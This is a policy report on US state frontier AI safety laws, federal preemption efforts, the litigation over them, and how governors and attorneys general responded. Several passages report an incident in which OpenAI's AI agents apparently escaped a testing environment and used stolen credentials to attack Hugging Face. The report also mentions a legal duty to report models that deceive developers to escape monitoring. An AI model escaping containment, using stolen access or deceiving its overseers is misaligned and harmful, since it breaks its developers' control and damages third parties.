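In Illinois, the main bargaining took place before the bill passed. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, had introduced a broader bill in February 2026, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which combined audits of frontier developers with child protection plans for chatbots. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a rival bill by fellow Democrat Bill Cunningham, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also have qualified by accepting European safety requirements or reaching an agreement with a federal agency, much as OpenAI had suggested to Newsom.

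In May, Edly-Allen replaced the text of SB 315, which had been pending in the Senate since 2025. The new version kept the audit provisions but left out those on chatbots, and it gave developers no liability shield. Cunningham became a co-sponsor.

OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that California, New York and Illinois could together set "a de facto national direction of travel". TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, objected to the audit because there were no established national standards for judging AI safety. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers.

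The startups' objection to the audit is weak, because only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue need an auditor. The law's large fines also apply only to developers of that size. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the network, made a better point about the future in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). He said that the definition of a frontier model could come to cover companies that adapt large open models, and that more companies would pass the $500 million threshold as the industry grew.

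Republicans had doubts about the audit too. John Curran, their leader in the state Senate, complained on May 13 that the bill would let his next-door neighbor serve as an auditor. Lawmakers then amended the bill at the request of Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency, which answers to Governor JB Pritzker. Schweikert reported that the changes specified who could conduct audits and how developers could protect confidential information. They also added disclosure filings and fees, and moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028. Curran voted for amendments in committee on May 20 and later became a co-sponsor.

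The Senate passed the bill on May 21 by 52 to 5, and the House passed it on May 27 by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. All five votes against it came from Republicans. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives must have voted yes. Eleven Republicans also signed on as sponsors, several only after the Senate had passed it. The White House was campaigning against such laws, but the two companies' support probably made it easier for Republicans to vote for SB 315, since they could do so without opposing the best-known developers it would regulate.

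Pritzker signed the bill in Chicago on July 6, 2026, with Anthropic representatives present (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. The developer must provide unredacted documents but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important departures and assesses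 the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit checks compliance and does not establish that a model is safe. Scott Wisor, the policy director of Secure AI, told Dougherty that a company could carry out every step in its framework, satisfy the auditor, and still release something risky. The audit mainly helps outsiders learn whether a company keeps its published promises, which California's regulators would otherwise have to find out for themselves. TechNet's objection also has some merit, since the act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field that has few. Developers and auditors have until 2028 to work out those standards.

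### Whether the three laws conflict

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
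| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | Above $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Disclosure filing with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
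| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the California, New York and Illinois laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and, in practice, a national compliance standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork".

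A developer can comply with all three laws at once. It can write one framework for all three states and publish one set of reports on its new models. If it sends incident reports to all three states within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. New York and Illinois adopted California's thresholds for determining which companies matter most.

A developer would still have different obligations in each state. It must send incident reports to different offices. For Illinois, it must file a disclosure statement every year, pay a share of the cost of administering the law, and, if privately held, name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York requires its own disclosure filing. The largest difference is the audit that Illinois requires. Dougherty reported that New York also requires a single audit when a developer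 first becomes large enough to qualify, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as the first such requirement. Crowell & Moring is more likely to be right, because New York took most of its final text from California's law, which requires no audit.

These differences add to developers' staff workload and legal fees, but none forces a company to train a different model for one state or keep a model out of another. That weakens the patchwork argument as it applies to frontier laws. The fines are also small, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it.

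The Illinois act requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk.

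The industry has a stronger case when it points out that each new law has added requirements. New York shortened California's reporting deadline and added filings, and Illinois then added the audit. Kudon complained that this broke the principle of three states "all following the same framework" in the first year of such laws. A fourth state could require a different kind of audit, and New York's regulator could write rules that the other two states lack. The laws are similar because governors and sponsors chose to copy California, and the next state is not required to do so.

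Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, twice their share of the population. Residents of the other 47 states also benefit from the published frameworks and audit summaries. However, they had no vote on the rules, a complaint that supporters of preemption make about California in particular.

Daniel Didech, the Illinois law's Democratic sponsor in the state House, said a federal approach would be best but that Congress had not acted, according to a report on longform.social. The act accordingly allows federal rules to take its place even without preemption. The state's emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are substantially equivalent to the act or stricter, and a developer that meets a designated standard counts as complying with the act. California has a similar provision,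 but only for incident reports.

The Illinois provision applies only if the federal standard itself requires independent audits. If Congress required only safety frameworks and incident reports, Illinois would still require developers to undergo an annual audit unless the federal law preempted that requirement.

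## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after an attempt to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the defense bill failed. Ted Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, stood beside him in the Oval Office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to consult Sacks at nearly every step.

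Trump argued that 50 sets of rules are hard on startups, that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond their own borders. He singled out only one state law, Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. Since an executive order cannot cancel a state law, he told federal agencies to work against such laws by other means until Congress passes a "minimally burdensome national standard". A year later the agencies had carried out only part of the order.

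| Tool | Due | Position by early December 2026 | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Exists since January 9; the department has joined one xAI lawsuit and filed a statement in another | Needs a ground in the Constitution or existing federal law |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | No sign of publication | Has no legal force of its own |
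| Conditions on leftover broadband money | March 11 | States still lacked full guidance at the end of September | Congress sets the terms of the program |
| Conditions on other federal grants | None | No known case of a state losing money | Same |
| Federal Communications Commission reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | No sign that the 90 days have begun | Doubtful power over AI models |
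| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | March 11 | Proposed on July 1, not final | A policy statement is not a regulation |
| Recommendation for legislation | None | Published March 20 | Congress has to pass it |

### The Commerce Department's list and the broadband money

Lutnick had 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. At a minimum, he had to identify laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The White House puts Colorado's act in the first group. The second group could include the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen, lists transparency requirements among the likely targets.

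An early ruling suggests that disclosure rules may be hard to overturn. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend California's law on training-data summaries while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenges it. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge found that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it would probably win. A challenger with stronger evidence might do better.

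Some Republicans in Congress encouraged the Commerce Department in a letter published by the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. They wrote that "conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent" state rules threatened American leadership in AI and that general laws already protect consumers from many of AI's risks.

The department missed its March 11 deadline, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported. It still had not published the list when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, after the Justice Department went to court in late April. In late November, Broadband Breakfast did not include a list among the main federal moves of the past year. Axios attributed the agencies' delays to short deadlines and the difficulty of devising new policies that would survive in court. The delay may also be political, since a candid list would probably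 have to address laws in Republican states.

The delay has held up other parts of the order. Trump told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the $42 billion broadband program, to make states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds". These are the roughly $20 billion left over once states have paid to build networks. Without a list, the agency has no official way to tell which states to exclude.

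Even with a list, the condition would be open to challenge, because none of the terms Congress set for the program concerns state AI laws. The Supreme Court has also held that conditions on federal grants should relate to the purpose of the grant. That probably explains why the order requires the agency to describe how differing state AI laws threaten the broadband networks the program funds. The link is weak, since a rule on how employers screen job applicants, for example, has little to do with laying cable in a rural county.

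NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on June 30 that guidance on the broadband funds would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). State officials had a new policy notice in early September, but *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that they should not expect more guidance soon. By the end of the month, the Commerce Department had repeatedly missed its own deadlines. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that senators of both parties, including Republicans Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Susan Collins of Maine, were asking for answers. The delay has affected states whether or not they regulate AI, so it is a poor way to punish those that do.

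Trump also asked every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state with an AI law that conflicts with the order would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while receiving the money. The agreement would avoid the usual legal question of whether federal law preempts the state's. A similar worry arose in California in November, when advocacy groups urged the state to refuse $1.4 billion in broadband money for fear of losing state regulations. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that NTIA kept its conditions after receiving a letter from the state's utility regulator.

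The threat has not stopped states from legislating. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data policy, told the Associated Press in June that state lawmakers, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of Illinois's frontier law, told the AP, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." But a count of bills doesn't show how many sponsors softened or never filed. Axios reported that White House officials had been calling legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills the officials disliked. Such calls cost less than a lawsuit and leave little public record.

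### The Colorado case

The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, one day before the deadline. The founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), draws the task force's members from the department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. Its grounds for challenging state laws are the same as the order's (interstate commerce, preemption by existing federal regulations, or anything else unlawful). In November 2026, the department formed a separate group to coordinate its own cases on AI misuse (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

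Colorado was the obvious first target. Its 2024 act covered AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning results that disfavor people because of traits such as race. The definition excluded the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

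Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In March 2026 he released replacement language under which a developer would be liable for discriminatory results if its customer had used the product as designed. The customer would be liable if it had modified the product or used it in a way the developer did not intend, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

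xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9. It made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. On April 24 the United States asked to join the case on xAI's side. Weiser did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day, as the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows.

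The government argued that the act's effort to prevent discrimination was itself discriminatory. The act required deployers to watch for unequal results and correct them. The government reasoned that some disparities are inevitable, so companies facing liability would adjust their systems by race or sex until the disparities disappeared. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Justice Department's civil rights work, accused states like Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Sacks wrote that "AI models should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

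The government's argument is strongest against the diversity exemption, which treats some discrimination as lawful because of its purpose. It is weaker against the duty of care, because a company that finds its hiring software rejecting too many older applicants can drop a badly chosen criterion for everyone without treating anyone differently by age.

Procedure also helps explain why the government argued equal protection. Domenico let the government join the case because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives it an unconditional right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. It has no such right in a dispute about interstate commerce, the first ground in Trump's order, and Jenner & Block noted that the government's complaint did not mention the Colorado act's effects on other states. The Colorado filing is therefore a poor model for challenging the frontier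 laws, whose duties do not depend on race or sex.

All sides then agreed to a pause, and on April 27 a magistrate judge suspended the case and barred Weiser from enforcing the act or opening an investigation under it. The order also covers any replacement enacted in the same legislative session. It lasts until 14 days after a ruling on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction. xAI has not yet made that request and need not do so until 28 days after the state adopts final rules. Weiser gave up little at the time, because legislators were about to rewrite the act.

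On May 14 Polis signed the notice-based replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had published his language before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not start the rewrite, though the White House could still count the new law as a success. It is harder to judge how much the December order influenced him, because he had wanted changes since 2024.

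The docket showed no ruling on the merits by mid-November, but xAI and the government have kept Colorado from enforcing its original act or the milder replacement, without having to prove that either is unconstitutional.

### How far the administration has gone to court

The Colorado docket shows that in April the federal government joined a company's lawsuit against a state AI law and filed its own complaint. The government's announcement did not mention the task force, so nobody outside the department can be sure that the order prompted this step, though Jenner & Block thought it "could well be a product" of the order. The Associated Press wrote in June that the White House had given "no indication" of enforcing the order by going to court against a state AI law. That is true only in a narrow sense, because the government joined an existing lawsuit and the order's role is uncertain.

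In August the department also filed a statement of interest in xAI's lawsuit over a Minnesota law that bars websites, apps and software makers from letting users create fake nude images of identifiable people. Companies can face penalties of up to $500,000 even if they neither knew of nor intended the result. xAI had sued in July on free speech grounds. Constantin (2026) noted in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the statement took no side on whether to suspend the law, although some reports described the government as backing the company. The department argued that Minnesota's rule reached further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry.

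Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law in September, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. But on October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The appeals court has not decided whether the law is constitutional.

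The Minnesota filing is awkward for the White House, which had said it would not target state laws that protect children. Minnesota says it passed its law partly because of the "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material that AI products generate. But the order's child safety exception applies only to the legislation Trump asked his advisers to draft and does not limit which laws the task force may challenge.

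### The agency routes and EPIC's reply

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, has the task that matters most for state frontier AI laws. Within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list, its chairman must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state rules. A valid standard could displace much of what California, New York and Illinois require. The commission would first have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models, which its governing statutes do not mention.

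The Federal Trade Commission went further. On July 1, nearly four months late, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The commission reasons that a company deceives consumers if it presents altered output as accurate, and that a state law against algorithmic discrimination may force a company to alter accurate output. The company would then break federal law by obeying state law, so in the commission's words, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

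As Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Colorado had by then already repealed the act the commission was writing about. The reasoning also has weaknesses. Much of what Colorado regulated, such as a score that ranks job applicants, is a prediction or a judgment and has no single truthful value. A company could also comply with both laws by disclosing that it had adjusted its system to reduce bias, since it would then not be deceiving anyone.

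Four days after Trump signed the order, Alan Butler, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". In comments on July 31, EPIC told the Federal Trade Commission that the agency also "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

Butler is right about the president, but the commission could reply that it is only interpreting a statute, and that the statute itself preempts state law. Courts would decide whether that interpretation is correct, and they need not defer to a policy statement. The statement is more likely to be useful to companies in lawsuits, where one sued under a state bias law could cite it as the federal government's view.

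### The request for legislation and the Republican response

Trump also sought legislation, implicitly acknowledging that the order's other tools were limited. He told Sacks and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The recommendation had to spare otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on state governments' own purchasing and use of AI. Sacks and Kratsios could add other exceptions. The listed exceptions did not include frontier AI laws or rules on employment decisions.

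The White House published the resulting framework on March 20, 2026. It is a four-page list of priorities for Congress, not a bill. It asks Congress to preempt state laws that impose undue burdens and to bar states from regulating AI development, which would cover the state frontier laws. It also asks Congress to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Because the framework was brief, Republicans could endorse it without settling what federal duties would replace the state laws.

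Marsha Blackburn, who had brought down the 2025 moratorium, tried to settle that question in her own, much longer draft the same month. She named it the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and presented it as a way to write the president's policy into law. It set a national standard, required AI developers to guard against foreseeable harm to users, and protected children online and people's voices and likenesses. This was close to the bargain she had demanded in 2025, but it was hard to reconcile with a "minimally burdensome" standard, because that duty of care would give injured users new grounds to sue.

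In April, House Republicans introduced two privacy bills, on personal and financial data, that would override state laws, and said they would turn to AI next. Congress had failed for years to pass a national privacy law, largely because of disputes over preemption, and taking up privacy first brought those disputes into the AI debate. In June, leading members of both parties responded to a bipartisan House draft on AI with what the Associated Press called "withering criticism." Meanwhile, the Republican governors of Florida and Utah were defending their states' right to regulate.

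## Florida, Utah and the governors who defend state authority

The Republican governors of Florida and Utah have openly disagreed with President Trump about AI, but on different matters. In 2026 Ron DeSantis of Florida tried to pass state rules on chatbots and children, but the Republican-controlled legislature blocked them. Spencer Cox of Utah asked Congress to regulate frontier AI while Trump insisted it needed no new rules.

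### DeSantis and the Florida House

DeSantis called his main proposal an "AI Bill of Rights". According to AI Law Wiki's *Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*, it would have required companion chatbot services to refuse accounts to minors without parental consent, show parents their children's conversations, and let parents limit use. It would also have restricted government contracts with certain AI companies. The Florida Senate passed the bill by 35 to 2 on March 4, but it died in the House.

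On April 15 DeSantis added the bill, along with one on vaccine exemptions, to the agenda of a special session on redrawing the state's congressional districts. In his proclamation, DeSantis (2026) cited Florida's duty to protect residents, "especially minors", from "dangerous and deceptive practices of large technology companies".

House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican, rejected both the AI and vaccine bills on April 28, the first day of the session. He told members that nobody had filed House bills on either subject, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026). Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026) reported that the Senate passed the AI bill again that day and the House refused it again. DeSantis accused House Republicans of siding with the "Big Tech cartel". The Miami Herald (2026)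 quoted cruder language from a video on the dangers of unregulated AI, which raised the question of whether lawmakers would vote for "the digital Epsteins".

Perez also argued that AI policy belongs at the federal level, according to WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*. There is a reasonable case for that view, since a chatbot company sells much the same product in every state and would have to identify which users are Florida children. But the federal bill that Trump requested in December was meant to leave state rules on child safety and state purchasing in place, so Perez was deferring to Congress on at least two subjects that Trump was willing to leave to Florida.

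It is hard to tell how much AI policy affected the outcome. DeSantis and Perez had long feuded, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis frustrated after state House speaker denies consideration* (2026), and News From The States described the House under Perez as "staunchly opposed to most DeSantis ideas". The vaccine bill failed the same morning for reasons that cannot have involved federal authority over AI. The state Senate, which Republicans also control, had passed the AI bill twice. The House's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how many Florida Republicans side with the White House, although Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) fairly describes the party as divided over whether states should regulate the industry.

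In June, DeSantis called preemption without a federal framework "an amnesty for Big Tech". That charge would be harder to make against a federal law with real duties, so his position leaves room for a bargain, as Marsha Blackburn's did in 2025.

Other Florida Republicans took a harder line as the November elections approached. On September 8 Attorney General James Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). Such penalties go well beyond the fines in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Their severity in practice would depend largely on whether prosecutors had to prove that the company knew about the crime. Using criminal law could also affect whether Congress preempts the proposal, because the moratorium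 the U.S. House passed in 2025 exempted state laws with criminal penalties.

The Florida House has since changed its tone. Sam Garrison, who succeeded Perez as speaker in November, called on members to treat the dangers of AI as urgent. Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026), in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*, noted that the chamber had deferred to Washington on AI for the previous two years. A photograph in WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026) shows Garrison standing beside Perez at the April 28 press conference. A summer of alarming news about AI may have changed his mind. House Republicans may also have found it easier to support AI rules once the cause was no longer mainly associated with DeSantis, who leaves office in January 2027.

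### Cox's appeal to Congress

Cox was responding to a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On July 16 Hugging Face reported that an unknown party was attacking it. Within a week OpenAI acknowledged that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials. Cox told CBS in September that the incident "should be very concerning to everyone" and that he was embarrassed by Congress's response.

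In an open letter on September 14, Utah's governor asked Congress for mandatory reporting of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, and independent evaluations of the most advanced models. He also wanted the United States to stop selling China the components needed to build such models. KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* reported that he ruled out a moratorium on AI development and wanted government and industry to work together.

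These requests resemble the duties in the state frontier laws, except for the ban on sales to China, which only the federal government could impose. Utah has no such law, although Doug Fiefia, the legislator who fought the 2025 moratorium, proposed an AI transparency bill that the White House opposed. Cox asked Congress for "a consistent national framework for the development of frontier AI", which sounds close to the single federal standard that Trump has demanded, but the two disagree about what the standard should contain.

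Trump responded to the growing alarm the same day, writing that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said the companies are primarily responsible for safety, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune said he was open to "light touch" regulation.

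Trump is right that existing law covers some of this conduct. Breaking into a company's computers with stolen credentials is usually a crime, and state attorneys general have said they are using existing state laws against frontier developers. But prosecutors normally act after the harm is done, and they may struggle to show criminal intent when no employee told the agents to break in. Cox's proposals would give officials information earlier, when a company could still fix a model or delay its release.

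The concern about China is more substantial. If new duties slowed American developers but not Chinese ones, the United States could fall behind without reducing the worldwide risk. Cox's request to cut off components addresses part of that concern. His reporting and whistleblower rules would also place little burden on developers, and those in California already follow similar rules.

### Why these Republicans resist Washington

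Republicans give several reasons for resisting the White House on AI, and each would lead to a different deal in Congress. A governor who objects on states' rights grounds would dislike a federal ceiling even if its rules were strict. Seventeen Republican governors made this argument in a 2025 letter to Congress, although they also complained that no federal rules were ready.

Child protection is easier for a federal law to accommodate. DeSantis's chatbot proposals would largely survive if the law included a well-drafted clause preserving state protections for minors. Such a clause could win over Republicans who care mainly about children, but it would not preserve state frontier AI laws.

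Distrust of large technology companies leads to demands for liability. It underlies both Uthmeier's criminal penalties and DeSantis's talk of a cartel and an amnesty. Officials who share this distrust are likely to judge a federal bill by whether it still lets someone punish or sue a company. They might see a bill that required safety reports but blocked lawsuits as another favor to the industry.

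Cox is mainly worried about severe risks from frontier models, and for him a strong federal law could be better than any state law. A model that escapes its developer's control will not stay in one state, and Utah has little power over a laboratory in San Francisco. Unlike a politician committed to states' rights, he could in principle accept a federal law that barred states from setting stricter rules on development, if its safety requirements were strong enough.

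The four concerns overlap. DeSantis has combined concerns about states' rights, children and large technology companies in a single campaign, and Cox wants to protect Utah's residents as well as regulate frontier models. Both oppose a moratorium that offers nothing in return. They might disagree about a serious federal safety law that displaced state rules on AI development.

### The governors' principles

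Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, began organizing a bipartisan group of governors on AI at the start of October, just after Congress left Washington for the midterm campaign without addressing the subject. Moore called Trump's recent meeting with AI executives a "billionaire boys club" and told the Associated Press that governors "cannot just sit on our hands" (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*).

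By then several states had acted on their own. In September the Democratic governors of Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia issued executive orders or took other steps to set standards for AI. Cox and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, were cracking down on data center development, even though Abbott had not signed the Republican governors' letter in 2025. But opposing data centers is different from regulating models.

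Moore chairs the National Governors Association, which published its principles for AI on November 22. Two Democrats, Moore and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Cox, led the work. They used Trump's language in calling their group the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, but their principles include more regulation than he wants. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) presents the principles as advice to the incoming Congress and as a way to make state rules more consistent.

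The governors want the federal government to handle national and international risks as companies develop AI, and states to protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use it. *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other principles, including help for workers facing disruption and safeguards that match the evidence of risk. The governors also say that federal and state rules should not duplicate one another or favor large companies over small ones. They want independent safety reviews of advanced models and would require developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents.

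The governors answer the White House's argument about China by saying that the country will not win the AI race unless the public trusts the technology. Charles (2026), in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, criticized them for demanding a say in regulating something they concede they do not fully understand. That is awkward for the governors, but members of Congress would have the same problem. Independent reviews are one way for officials to learn more before they write detailed rules.

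The principles protect state power less than they first appear to. They divide authority roughly between development and deployment, as does the bipartisan House draft with the three-year sunset, so a supporter of that draft could reasonably claim that the governors had accepted its basic idea. Under this division, states would keep chatbot rules for children, but the frontier laws would be in a much weaker position because they regulate developers.

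The governors tried to limit that reading. Charles reported that they cautioned Congress against interfering with state laws and said they would judge any attempt at preemption against the association's existing Principles of Federalism, but they did not reject preemption outright. None of the four leaders' states has a frontier law to lose. Gavin Newsom, Kathy Hochul and JB Pritzker, who signed the three frontier laws, have more at stake in how Congress reads the principles.

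Congress could write one national rule that developers follow in practice without displacing state law. If it adopted the safety reviews the governors want, and those reviews counted as audits, Illinois could accept them under the provision of its act that recognizes equivalent federal standards. New York and California could amend their laws to do the same.

### The attorneys general's letter

Two months before the governors published their principles, state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI but insisted on keeping state laws. Letitia James of New York led the letter, dated September 23, 2026, which the group released the next day. Its 26 signers were the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. Some reports, including ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026), counted 23 states, but the list in that article includes 24 with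 New York.

The signatories were 24 Democrats, one Republican and one independent, if American Samoa's attorney general is counted as an independent, as Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* does. The press releases called the coalition bipartisan, though Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was the only Republican. The letter against the defense bill moratorium ten months earlier had far more Republican support.

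| Letter | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Sent to | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 22 | 11 | 3 | Congress | No ban on state AI laws |
| August 2026 | 0 | 15 | 0 | OpenAI | Preserve records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests |
| September 2026 | 24 | 1 | 1 | Congress | Federal regulation that leaves state laws in force |

Republican attorneys general were still interested in AI. Fifteen of them, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early August about the Hugging Face attack. According to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026), they cited an interim report that the agent had carried out more than 17,000 attacker actions. Drummond was the only one to sign both that letter and the September one.

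The September letter asked for a much larger federal role. James and her colleagues wanted federal experts to oversee safety testing and the government to investigate incidents and publish its findings. They also wanted international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent "harmful superintelligence", meaning dangerous systems far more capable than people. Republicans who opposed a ban on state laws could still be wary of these proposals, so they may have preferred to use the powers they already had to put pressure on a company.

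Politics probably played a part too. The letter appeared less than six weeks before the midterm elections, and Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, called Trump "worse than useless" when he announced it. Insurance Journal reported that Utah's Republican attorney general had helped lead the November 2025 effort. He did not sign the September letter, even though Cox had asked Congress for frontier rules nine days before its date.

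The attorneys general's final demand was a "prohibition on preemption of state laws", along with full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They wanted federal rules in addition to state ones, which would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline and give protection to residents of states without a frontier law. An explicit prohibition would also stop courts from inferring preemption.

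State enforcement matters because the effect of a federal duty depends on the officials who enforce it. The Trump administration opposes new AI regulation, so an agency under its control might rarely use new powers. State attorneys general could bring cases themselves if Congress let them, as they already can under the federal law on children's online privacy.

Some signatories may be more open to compromise than the letter suggests. Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, wrote in his own letter to Congress about the 2025 moratorium that it would be "appropriate" for a robust and protective federal law to preempt state regulation if state attorneys general could enforce that law. In September 2026 he signed a demand for no preemption at all. He may have changed his mind after the federal government joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, or he may see the demand as an opening position in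 negotiations with Congress.

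## The House bills of 2026 and their changing preemption clauses

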